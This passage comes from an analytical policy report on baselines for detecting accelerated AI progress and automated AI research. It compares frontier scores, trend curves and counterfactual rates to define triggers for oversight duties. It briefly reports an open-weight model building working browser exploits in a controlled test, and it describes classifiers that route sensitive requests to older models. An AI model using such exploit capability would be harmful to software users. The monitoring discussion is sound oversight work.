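For Meta, the terms are 13.9 and 5.6 points. The second is a catch-up jump, meaning progress toward a level that others have already reached. A company can catch up without automating any research, by adopting published methods, hiring from rivals or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

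Moonshot, a Chinese developer, improved faster. Its Kimi K3 scored 157.33 in July 2026, 6.8 points above Kimi K2.7 Code, released 34 days earlier. That is a rate of 73 points a year, more than five times the frontier's rate since September 2024, which Epoch puts at 14 points a year. Kimi K3 was still about five points below Fable 5. The rate is also high partly because it is measured from K2.7 Code, which had not beaten Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. Measured from K2.6, the gain is 6.3 points in 87 days, or 27 points a year.

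Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, according to Epoch AI. An open-weight developer could therefore gain 8 points in one release just by catching up with them. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

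The rule should not exempt followers altogether, because a company in second or third place can automate its research too, and a catch-up jump would then be the first visible sign. Subtracting the rise in the frontier from each company's gain would also fail if AI sped up research everywhere, because it would remove the acceleration that the rule is supposed to find.

### How the industry frontier is built

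A frontier series consists of each model that scored higher than every model released before it. Epoch AI built one that runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then on, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Among them, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times", which makes the race sound more even than it was. Merging the separate lists of reasoning and non-reasoning models in Epoch's September edition also gives 17 record setters after GPT-4, but only nine took the lead from a different company. In the other eight cases OpenAI beat its own record, as when it followed GPT-5.3 Codex with GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro.

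When models set records often, each record tends to be only slightly higher than the last. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about 1.9 points in seven weeks, and the actual steps in the September edition averaged 2.1 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, each raised the record by more than six points, but none of the 11 record-setting models after them raised it by more than 3.2.

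Epoch counts any increase in the central score as a new record. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points. Epoch acknowledges that some leads ended when a new model scored higher by a margin within the confidence intervals, and that several would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Epoch also ranks old models by their current scores, which may differ from the scores a regulator would have seen on the day of release.

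Annualized rates of improvement between successive record holders are erratic for the same reason. OpenAI's o3 came 16 days after Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 2.4 points more, a rate of 55 points a year. GPT-5 Pro came 61 days after GPT-5 and scored only slightly more, a rate of less than 2 points a year. Neither rate is a sensible estimate of how fast the industry's best models were improving in 2025.

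Later scores show that steps need not stay small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The scores for Astra and Fable 5.2 come from different editions of the index, and another model may have held the record in between. Still, an eight-point gap between successive leaders would be unusual.

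### Missing models and shared acceleration

The public frontier includes only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. In its June data, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, is listed without a score. GPT-5.5 Pro therefore held the public record in May 2026, whether or not the Anthropic model was better. A rule based on the public series would not begin to reflect such a model's capabilities until its developer or a competitor released something comparable.

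Safeguards create a less obvious gap between a public product and the model underneath it. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect certain kinds of request and can pass them to an older model. According to Anthropic's *System Card*, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model, then Opus 4.8. On those subjects, the public product can perform much like Opus 4.8 even though the underlying model is stronger. This matters for a rule on automated AI R&D, because work that accelerates frontier AI development is one of those subjects.

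The frontier series also doesn't show acceleration at companies that are not in the lead. No Anthropic model set a record between June 2024 and June 2026. Anthropic could have doubled its rate of progress during those two years without affecting the series, as long as it remained behind.

In the opposite case, every developer speeds up together. If the frontier's pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and new records came twice as often, each new leader would still be 1.9 points ahead of the last on average, and a rule based on the size of the lead would not detect the change. If companies kept their old release schedule instead, the average step would double to 3.8 points, not much larger than the 3.2-point step from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro at the existing pace.

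An auditor could detect a general acceleration more easily by comparing each company's new model with its previous one. The auditor would need to measure rates of improvement and have an earlier rate to compare them with, because a single pair of models gives only the new rate.

### Claude Fable 5 against both reference points

Fable 5 shows how much the results of the two approaches can differ on the same data. Released on 9 June 2026, it scores 162.48 in Epoch's September edition. The table compares it with four earlier Claude models and GPT-5.5 Pro, using scores from the same edition.

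| Reference point | Release date | ECI | Fable 5's lead, points | Days between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.73 | 4.75 | 12 | 144 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.93 | 6.55 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 154.98 | 7.50 | 124 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.97 | 12.51 | 197 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 0.77 | 47 | 6 |

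Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6 is 7.50 points in 124 days, or 7.50 / 124 × 365 = 22.1 points a year. Its gain over GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.77 points in 47 days, or 0.77 / 47 × 365 = 6.0 points a year. The gain over Opus 4.6 is almost ten times as large, but the annual rate is less than four times as high because the gain is spread over a longer period. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so Fable 5's rate of progress is 1.6 times the usual pace when measured from Opus 4.6 and less than half of it when measured from GPT-5.5 Pro.

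Opus 4.8 was the most recent Claude model before Fable 5, and comparing the two gives a rate of 144 points a year, more than ten times the frontier's. That rate is misleading because the two models happened to launch only 12 days apart. The harmonized rule requires a gap of at least three months, which excludes both Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, so the auditor compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Going back one more generation barely changes the rate, which is a reason to trust a figure in the low twenties.

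The gap of 7.50 points between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 can be divided into three parts. Opus 4.6 was 1.24 points behind the industry's best model at its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out the same day. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model before Fable 5, scored 5.49 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. Fable 5 scored 0.77 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, so about a tenth of Anthropic's gain was new to the industry.

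That tenth is also the least certain part of the calculation. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) are almost the same. Opus 4.6's interval ends at 156.6, well below Fable 5's, so there is little doubt that Anthropic's best model had improved. Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two models differ, since the errors in their scores may be related. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that allows direct comparisons between models.

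Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro depends on which edition of Epoch's scores is used. ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data behind Epoch's study of lead changes, Fable 5 has 161.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29, so Fable 5 never took the record. Fable 5 still leads Opus 4.6 in that edition, but the gap shrinks to 5.45 points, or 16 points a year.

A frontier comparison also depends on competitors' decisions. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5.5 Pro until the summer, the record holder in June would have been GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.55. Fable 5 would have beaten it by 3.9 points after 96 days, a rate of 15 points a year instead of 6, with no change in Anthropic's model or research.

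### Detecting automation and limiting danger

If the rule is meant to detect automated research, the developer's previous model is the better reference point. A sudden rise in capability at one company, while its competitors continue as before, suggests that something changed inside that company, and an auditor can look for the cause there. An auditor has no comparable starting point when the reference is the industry's best model. When successive records belong to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the rate of improvement between them doesn't measure the progress of any single research programme.

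If the purpose is to protect the public from new capabilities, the case for comparing a model with the industry's best is stronger. A model that sets a clear record may be able to find software flaws or design experiments that no earlier model could. A model that gains 20 points over its predecessor only to match its competitors may surprise its own engineers just as much, but governments and security teams have already had time to study similar models. A rule based on that gain would impose its heaviest duties on the company that is catching up rather than the one that set the record.

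This argument fails when danger begins behind the frontier, as it often does. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It derived them from security patches that had not yet reached users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards, so a catch-up jump can spread a dangerous ability even if it doesn't advance the frontier. That risk depends on how capable the model is and who can use it. Neither reference point measures this risk well, so a fixed limit on particular abilities would be more suitable.

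A company can influence the comparison with its own previous model by changing its release schedule. It has much less influence over the industry's best model, but the Fable 5 example shows that a competitor's release schedule can then change the company's result. A company may reasonably object to a duty that it could have avoided if a rival had launched a product in April.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) has suggested a rule that is based on the industry's best model but doesn't require measuring a rate of progress. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, adding that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard aimed the proposal at companies that say they want a slowdown. He himself would rather open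 recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it.

He published it on 10 June 2026, the day after the release of Fable 5, and criticised Anthropic for doing the reverse by using its best model for its own research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. A day later, Anthropic changed the safeguards to pass such requests to an Opus model. It kept the restriction, arguing that helping other developers build equally powerful systems could speed up AI development without ensuring equal precautions.

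A big advantage of a rule based on rank is that it doesn't require defining a normal rate of progress, so it needs no baseline period or threshold multiple. But Howard's "by definition" is too strong. A competitor with access to the best model could advance the frontier by using it to build a better one. The restriction would then apply to the new leader, and the old leader could do the same with the new leader's model. The rule would slow whichever company was ahead, but how much it slowed the industry would depend on how quickly other companies could overtake the leader.

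It would also depend heavily on a ranking that is often too close to call. In June 2026, the restriction would have fallen on Anthropic according to Epoch's September edition, but on OpenAI according to the earlier edition. The median lead is seven weeks, so the restriction would move between developers frequently, possibly in the middle of a training run. The overall leader may not even have the most useful model for AI research. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra the highest overall score, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks.

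Howard's rule would constrain a company most when it was far ahead of everyone else, and hardly at all when several companies were advancing quickly at similar levels. If Anthropic had gone back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for its research, it would have lost 4.75 points, about four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. If it could have used GPT-5.5 Pro instead, it would have lost less than one point.

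## Comparison with an extrapolated trend

A single earlier model is a shaky reference point, because it may have been unusually strong, unusually weak or launched at an odd time. A trend line draws on many models. To use one, an auditor fits a curve to past scores, extends it to the new model's release date and measures how far the new score lies above it. If the curve is a straight line, dividing the gap by its slope turns points into time:

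time ahead of trend = (C − Ĉ) / r

Here C is the model's score, Ĉ is the score the line gives for the model's release date, and r is the slope in points per year. The result is how many more years the line would have taken to reach the model's score.

Suppose five record-setting models score 100, 104, 111, 116 and 119 at half-yearly intervals. The best-fitting straight line starts at 100 and rises 10 points a year. Six months after the fifth model, a sixth scores 131. The line gives 125 for that date, so the model is 6 points above it, or 0.6 years (about seven months) ahead of trend.

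The same model gained 12 points on its predecessor in half a year, which is 2.4 times the usual pace. The trend accounts for 5 of those points, and another made up for the predecessor being a point below the line, at 119 instead of 120. Only the other 6 points are ahead of trend. Release dates also matter less than in a comparison with the predecessor. Delaying the model by three months would shorten its lead by three months, and splitting the gain across several small releases would not hide it.

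Measuring a jump in months also removes the dependence on units. A model is the same number of months ahead of the trend whether its capability is given as a score or as a time horizon, as long as the conversion between the two holds.

Measurement errors can also be expressed as time on the trend, and they can be large. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, METR's figure for the period since 2023, the trend takes about 15 months to rise from the lower bound to the upper bound. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more long tasks, which reduced the upper bound from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but that still leaves about five months of error on the high side.

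### AI Impacts' search for sudden progress

AI Impacts, a research group, made the fullest earlier use of this measure when it studied how often technologies leap ahead of their trends, as evidence on whether AI might do so. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. In its example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

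AI Impacts counted discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats each past trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It calculates the past rate as an average between two data points instead of fitting a line, and measures each gain from the last data point. In the invented series above, this method gives a past rate of 9.5 points a year and a lead of about nine months instead of seven. It also doesn't count a recovery as a discontinuity, even if a metric stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once.

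The researchers reconsidered the trend at every data point. One surprising advance did not change the expected rate, but after two in a row they usually started a new, faster trend from the third point. That delay is reasonable for bridges or ships, but at the AI frontier, where a record typically lasts about seven weeks, the expected rate would rise about three months after the first surprise.

AI Impacts drew on around 90 suggestions to investigate 38 trends, such as the size of ships, the height of buildings and the power of explosives. It found that 63 events had produced 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of these trends. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

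About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because it looked for trends that were likely to contain them and had no formal procedure for selecting cases. It also expects many minor errors in the data. Two early cotton gins appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, possibly because records of other early machines are missing.

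The size of a discontinuity can be misleading when past progress was very slow, because the calculation then divides by a slope close to zero. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of ten years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the largest jump in chess programs, in 2007, at a bit over five years of progress. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of competition results. But a ten-year threshold would be far too high for AI today. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a model would have to be 140 points above the trend to meet it, whereas Anthropic's and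 OpenAI's rules correspond to roughly one extra year of progress.

A large lead may be a sign that fast progress will continue. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* identifies 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for instance, a new superconductor worked at a temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the annual gain in the record temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. AI Impacts calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

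The measure can also miss a change of pace. When jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising 164. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend, because the new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the last. Frequent AI releases could hide a change of pace in the same way if an auditor compared each one only with its predecessor. Measuring each release from a fixed trend line avoids this, because the lead over the line accumulates.

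### How the choice of curve changes the result

The size of a jump relative to a trend can depend almost entirely on the curve used for the trend. When the SS *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, it had roughly six times the volume of any other vessel. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares its cargo capacity with the trend for the Royal Navy's largest warships. The ship was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

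The hyperbola fits the earlier warships well, and it removes every discontinuity of ten years or more from their record too. But it reaches infinite size in about 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could never be more than 11 years early, however large it was. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s gross tonnage until 1901, 43 years after its launch, so both curves gave poor forecasts.

With AI, the same disagreement can arise within months. Suppose the industry's longest time horizon is 2 hours in month 0 and 4 hours in month 12, and a model with an 8-hour horizon comes out in month 18. The four curves below all pass through the first two values.

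| Curve | Forecast for month 18 | When it reaches 8 hours | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, gaining 2 hours a year | 5 hours | Month 36 | 18 months |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 5.7 hours | Month 24 | 6 months |
| S-shaped, levelling off at 7 hours | 5 hours | Never | No finite value |
| Hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the last | 8 hours | Month 18 | None |

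Two data points cannot show which curve is right. METR had more, and found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But even a close fit to past data does not show that the trend will continue, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until its growth begins to slow.

### An S-curve that predicts a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. The paper fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025, before several of the models were released.

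The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in the horizon itself give most of the weight to the newest models. Missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 100 to the total squared error, while predicting 2 minutes for a model that manages 4 adds only 4. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

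They also give a reason to expect a plateau. Their more detailed model multiplies the contribution of the basic language model by that of reasoning, and each contribution follows its own S-curve. Reasoning began to improve rapidly just as progress in basic models slowed, so the product kept growing as if it were a single exponential. On this account, growth will continue only if another breakthrough drives it after reasoning slows. The detailed model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then level off.

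Later results count heavily against the simple S-curve. Such a curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, and Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion gives it a horizon of about three hours, so a curve passing near GPT-5 must level off below about six hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. That one measurement could easily be off by a factor of two, but other evidence also counts against the S-curve. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts of software skills made in January 2026 for the whole year already looked much too conservative a month later. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data through Claude Mythos in May 2026 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and did not challenge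 the exponential growth.

The detailed model is harder to test because its plateau begins at about the time METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models. Epoch's index is a better guide for that period. Its record score of 174, reported in November 2026, suggests that capability was still rising, although scores from different editions of the index are not strictly comparable.

### Trends that already include acceleration

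If a trend is faster than exponential, acceleration is expected. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) describes such progress with derivatives, where C(t) is capability at time t, C′ is the rate of improvement and C″ is its acceleration. C″ is also positive in ordinary exponential growth, so the two are distinguished by the proportional growth rate, C′/C, which is constant on an exponential but rises on a hyperbola. On the hyperbola in the table, this rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 a year during the first twelve months and doubles again in the next six.

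Time horizon can be defined in a way that makes its curve reach infinity on a particular date. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares how quickly models' success falls as tasks get longer with how quickly humans' success falls. When the two rates of decline match, the denominator in its formula is zero and the horizon is infinite. The post extrapolates the models' rate of decline to estimate when that will happen, but describes the trend as quite noisy.

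A hyperbola is a bad baseline for a rule meant to detect runaway progress, even if it fits the data well. The feedback loop that Forethought describes would produce a hyperbola, so a company whose progress was running away could be exactly on trend. Near the date when the curve becomes infinite, no model could be more than a few weeks ahead of the trend.

Economists face a similar problem with growth. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, according to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, so growth can speed up without departing from the historical trend. The AI researcher Paul Christiano avoids fitting a curve by comparing successive doublings. He calls an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A takeoff would be slow if doubling times fell from eight years to four, two and one,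 but fast if they fell straight from 20 years to one. The definition separates takeoffs that would give people a warning from those that would not, but it puts no limit on the final speed.

Apparent acceleration can also come from the scale. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption with the equation

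ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α is the model's ability and β sets how quickly success falls with difficulty. The function f, which they estimated from the data, converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in that range could put a model months ahead of an exponential trend.

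Extrapolation is still useful despite these problems. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that quantitative trend extrapolation has probably had a better record than intuition alone, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued. For a rule, the most important step is to fix the curve before anyone knows the new model's score. A straight line on a capability index is a sensible default, because it has described the frontier well and any lasting acceleration will show up as a growing lead over the line. The slope still needs a margin of error. Ho and colleagues estimate it at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a model 0.3 units above the line could be five to eight months ahead.

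### The rate expected without AI

All these curves describe progress as it happened, including any help from AI. A counterfactual baseline, like the one in Anthropic's current policy, leaves that help out. The invented figures below assume that the rate without AI stays at 10 points a year while AI's contribution grows.

| Year | Rate without AI | Observed rate | Ratio | Points gained because of AI, running total |
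|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |

By year 4, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. But an auditor who used the average observed rate of the first three years, 13.3 points, as the baseline would find a ratio of only 1.5. The observed rate already includes AI's contribution, so it differs more from the rate without AI as that contribution grows.

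More computing power or a clever human idea raises the counterfactual baseline, because it would have sped up progress without AI too. Suppose a new data centre adds 5 points in year 4, with or without AI. The rate without AI rises from 10 to 15 and the observed rate from 20 to 25, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.7. But the ratio of the observed rate to the earlier observed average rises from 1.5 to 1.9, which makes the company's progress look more abnormal by that baseline.

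An analyst estimating the counterfactual needs to know how fast computing power and the human research workforce are growing, how much each adds to progress, and how much of the work AI does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) brings together some of these inputs. It puts the growth of time horizons at about 6.9-fold a year, or 1.93 in natural logarithms. It adopts an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of this growth and more computing power for the rest, which gives 0.89 a year from algorithms and 1.04 from computing power.

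Suppose AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, and the two parts add together. If AI made that work 1.9 times as fast, the factor METR estimated for one of Anthropic's internal models, the rate without AI would be 0.89/1.9 + 1.04 = 1.51. The observed rate of 1.93 would be only 1.3 times as high. Even if AI accounted for all the progress on algorithms, the ratio would be 1.93/1.04, or less than 1.9, so the overall rate would not have doubled. If humans could have sustained the current pace without AI, AI would have to make algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate.

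The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Researchers discover algorithms by running experiments, so computing power contributes to both parts. The answer also depends on how easily one research input can replace another, known as the elasticity of substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a central value of 0.61, with a range from 0, where the scarcest input limits everything else, to 0.83. It also measures the growth of time horizons since 2023 because AI has been helping with research in that period, which is a reason to exclude those years from a baseline without AI.

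The words "without AI" are also ambiguous. They could mean that the company had never used AI in its research, in which case it might have hired more engineers and would now be working with weaker models. Or they could mean taking AI away today from a company whose staff and software depend on it. Research might then slow drastically for months, which would make AI's contribution look very large. A rule needs to specify which comparison to use.

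The argument for the counterfactual baseline is that it isolates the feedback loop. Gains a company makes by buying chips or hiring good researchers do not count as abnormal. The baseline can also reveal when AI is compensating for a slowdown in human progress, which would not show up as a departure from the trend.

The main weakness of a baseline without AI is that outsiders cannot observe it. Once every serious developer uses AI, there is no comparable company doing research without it. A developer could ask some teams to work without AI for a while, but this would measure the speed of particular tasks, not the progress of a whole company. Anterola and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with biological weapons, where setting a baseline means estimating how likely attackers would be to succeed without AI. Experts can make structured guesses, but there is no record of such attacks to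 check them against.

A company that estimates its own baseline also has an incentive to set it high. In year 4 of the table, an estimate of 12 points a year instead of 10 would lower the ratio from 2 to 1.7, and nobody outside the company could prove the estimate wrong. A regulator could use a published trend line as the trigger, and let a company that exceeds it open its records to show that chips or hiring were responsible. That would place the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence, but it would still miss a company whose progress stayed on trend only because of its AI.

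## Choosing the baseline period

Using a published trend line avoids having to guess at a baseline without AI, but it still requires choosing a start date and an end date. In the record so far, changing those dates alone can put the same progress above or below a threshold.

### The break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the industry frontier, and a computer chose a date in April 2024 as the best place for the lines to meet. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward, a slope ratio of 1.95. The paper counts progress as accelerating only if the ratio exceeds 2, so the largest known change of pace at the frontier narrowly failed to qualify.

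That result uses the years before the break as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the whole data set, the frontier's average rate is 0.55 units a year and the faster pace is only 1.25 times normal, although the models and scores are the same.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports the same break in ECI points, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, so the data don't show whether the rate doubled. The interval for the date of the break is also wide, from March 2023 to August 2024. The change in time horizons is smaller. Ho and colleagues cite a possible shift in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75, while Epoch AI finds an acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

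Sorting models by type instead of date gives a larger ratio. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. In the September 2026 edition of the ECI, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. This ratio is larger than the one from sorting by date partly because the slower lines start at different times. The slower line in the first ECI comparison begins in December 2021, while the non-reasoning line begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, just before a year in which the record score barely rose.

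### One recent rate, seven baselines

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and has an ECI score of 150. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 when OpenAI released it in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in 392 days, or 15.8 points a year. (Lee's score of 166 for Astra would make the rate 14.9.) The table divides 15.8 by each of seven possible baseline rates. The two rates on either side of the April 2024 break come from the December 2025 edition of the index, and the other five come from the September 2026 edition. The rates between pairs of models are calculated directly from Epoch's scores and are not published trend estimates.

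| Baseline | Points per year | GPT-5 to Astra as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, March 2023 to February 2024 | 0.3 | 48 |
| Non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Fitted line, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Fitted line for reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Fitted line, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 1.0 |
| 2024, from GPT-4's standing record to o1 | 17.1 | 0.9 |
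| 2024, from Claude 3 Opus to o1 | 20.2 | 0.8 |

With a threshold multiple of two, recent progress is abnormal relative to the first two baselines and ordinary relative to the last four. The third is too close to the threshold to classify. Rounding its slope from 8.3 to 8 points a year raises the multiple from 1.90 to 1.98, and Epoch's 90% interval for the slope, 6 to 11 points a year, gives multiples from 1.4 to 2.6.

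The first row shows that a one-year baseline can be far too low. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.32 points after almost a year. A regulator who treated that year as normal would have set the twofold threshold at 0.7 points a year, and almost every later model would have crossed it. The gap also depends on the edition. It is 0.77 points in the December 2025 edition, which would more than double the baseline and cut the multiple from 48 to 20.

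The fourth and fifth rows have a different defect, which is that their baselines include GPT-5 and some later models and so overlap with the progress they are used to assess. A multiple close to one therefore shows only that the pace has been steady since 2024, not that this pace is normal.

### A baseline of 2024 alone

OpenAI's threshold uses progress in 2024 as its baseline, but two reasonable ways of measuring that year's progress on the ECI give different rates, shown in the last two rows of the table. One measures from the first record set in 2024, by Claude 3 Opus on 29 February, to the last, by o1 on 17 December. The record rose by 16.2 points in those 292 days, or 20.2 points a year. The other starts on 1 January, when GPT-4 still held the record. This adds 59 days but only 0.3 points, which lowers the rate to 17.1 points a year.

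Fitting a line through all six records of 2024 doesn't remove the problem. The slope is 21.0 points a year, or 18.2 if GPT-4's standing record on 1 January is included as a seventh point. A threshold of five times the 2024 rate could be anywhere from 86 to 105 points a year.

The year also contains two stretches with very different rates, so its average of 17 points a year describes neither. From 1 January to 20 June, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose at 8.1 points a year, about the same as before the April break. From then until o1, it rose at 25.7 points a year. The first reasoning models arrived in the second stretch and produced over three quarters of the year's gain.

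A year's gain can also depend on how models are dated. Epoch AI's data for its study of record holders list OpenAI's o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 but a release date of 16 April 2025. Using the earlier date places o3 in 2024 and raises that year's gain from 16.5 to 20.9 points. However, the score comes from the version OpenAI released in April, which may differ from the one it had in December.

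The choice of models and dates affects OpenAI's own example of a fivefold acceleration, a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. In Epoch's table, their release dates are 17 weeks apart. Counting from o1-preview, released in September 2024, gives 14 weeks to o3's publication and 31 weeks to its release. Five times faster, these intervals would be 3.4, 2.8 and 6.2 weeks. OpenAI could make its rule clearer by naming the two models and the dates it has in mind.

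### Doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024

The choice of baseline also matters for time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The slope ratio is the older doubling time divided by the newer one. Progress since 2024 is 196/89 = 2.2 times as fast as the average since 2019, but only 131/89 = 1.5 times as fast as the average since 2023. It would therefore meet a twofold threshold with the 2019 baseline but not with the 2023 baseline.

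All three periods end with the same models, so the longer ones also include the fast recent stretch. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, for the years before the 2024 shift. Using that figure as the baseline would raise the ratio to 2.4.

Newer work has not produced one agreed figure. In April 2026, Epoch AI used the same METR data and found strong evidence that growth had sped up relative to a single straight trend since 2023. But several accelerating curves predicted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

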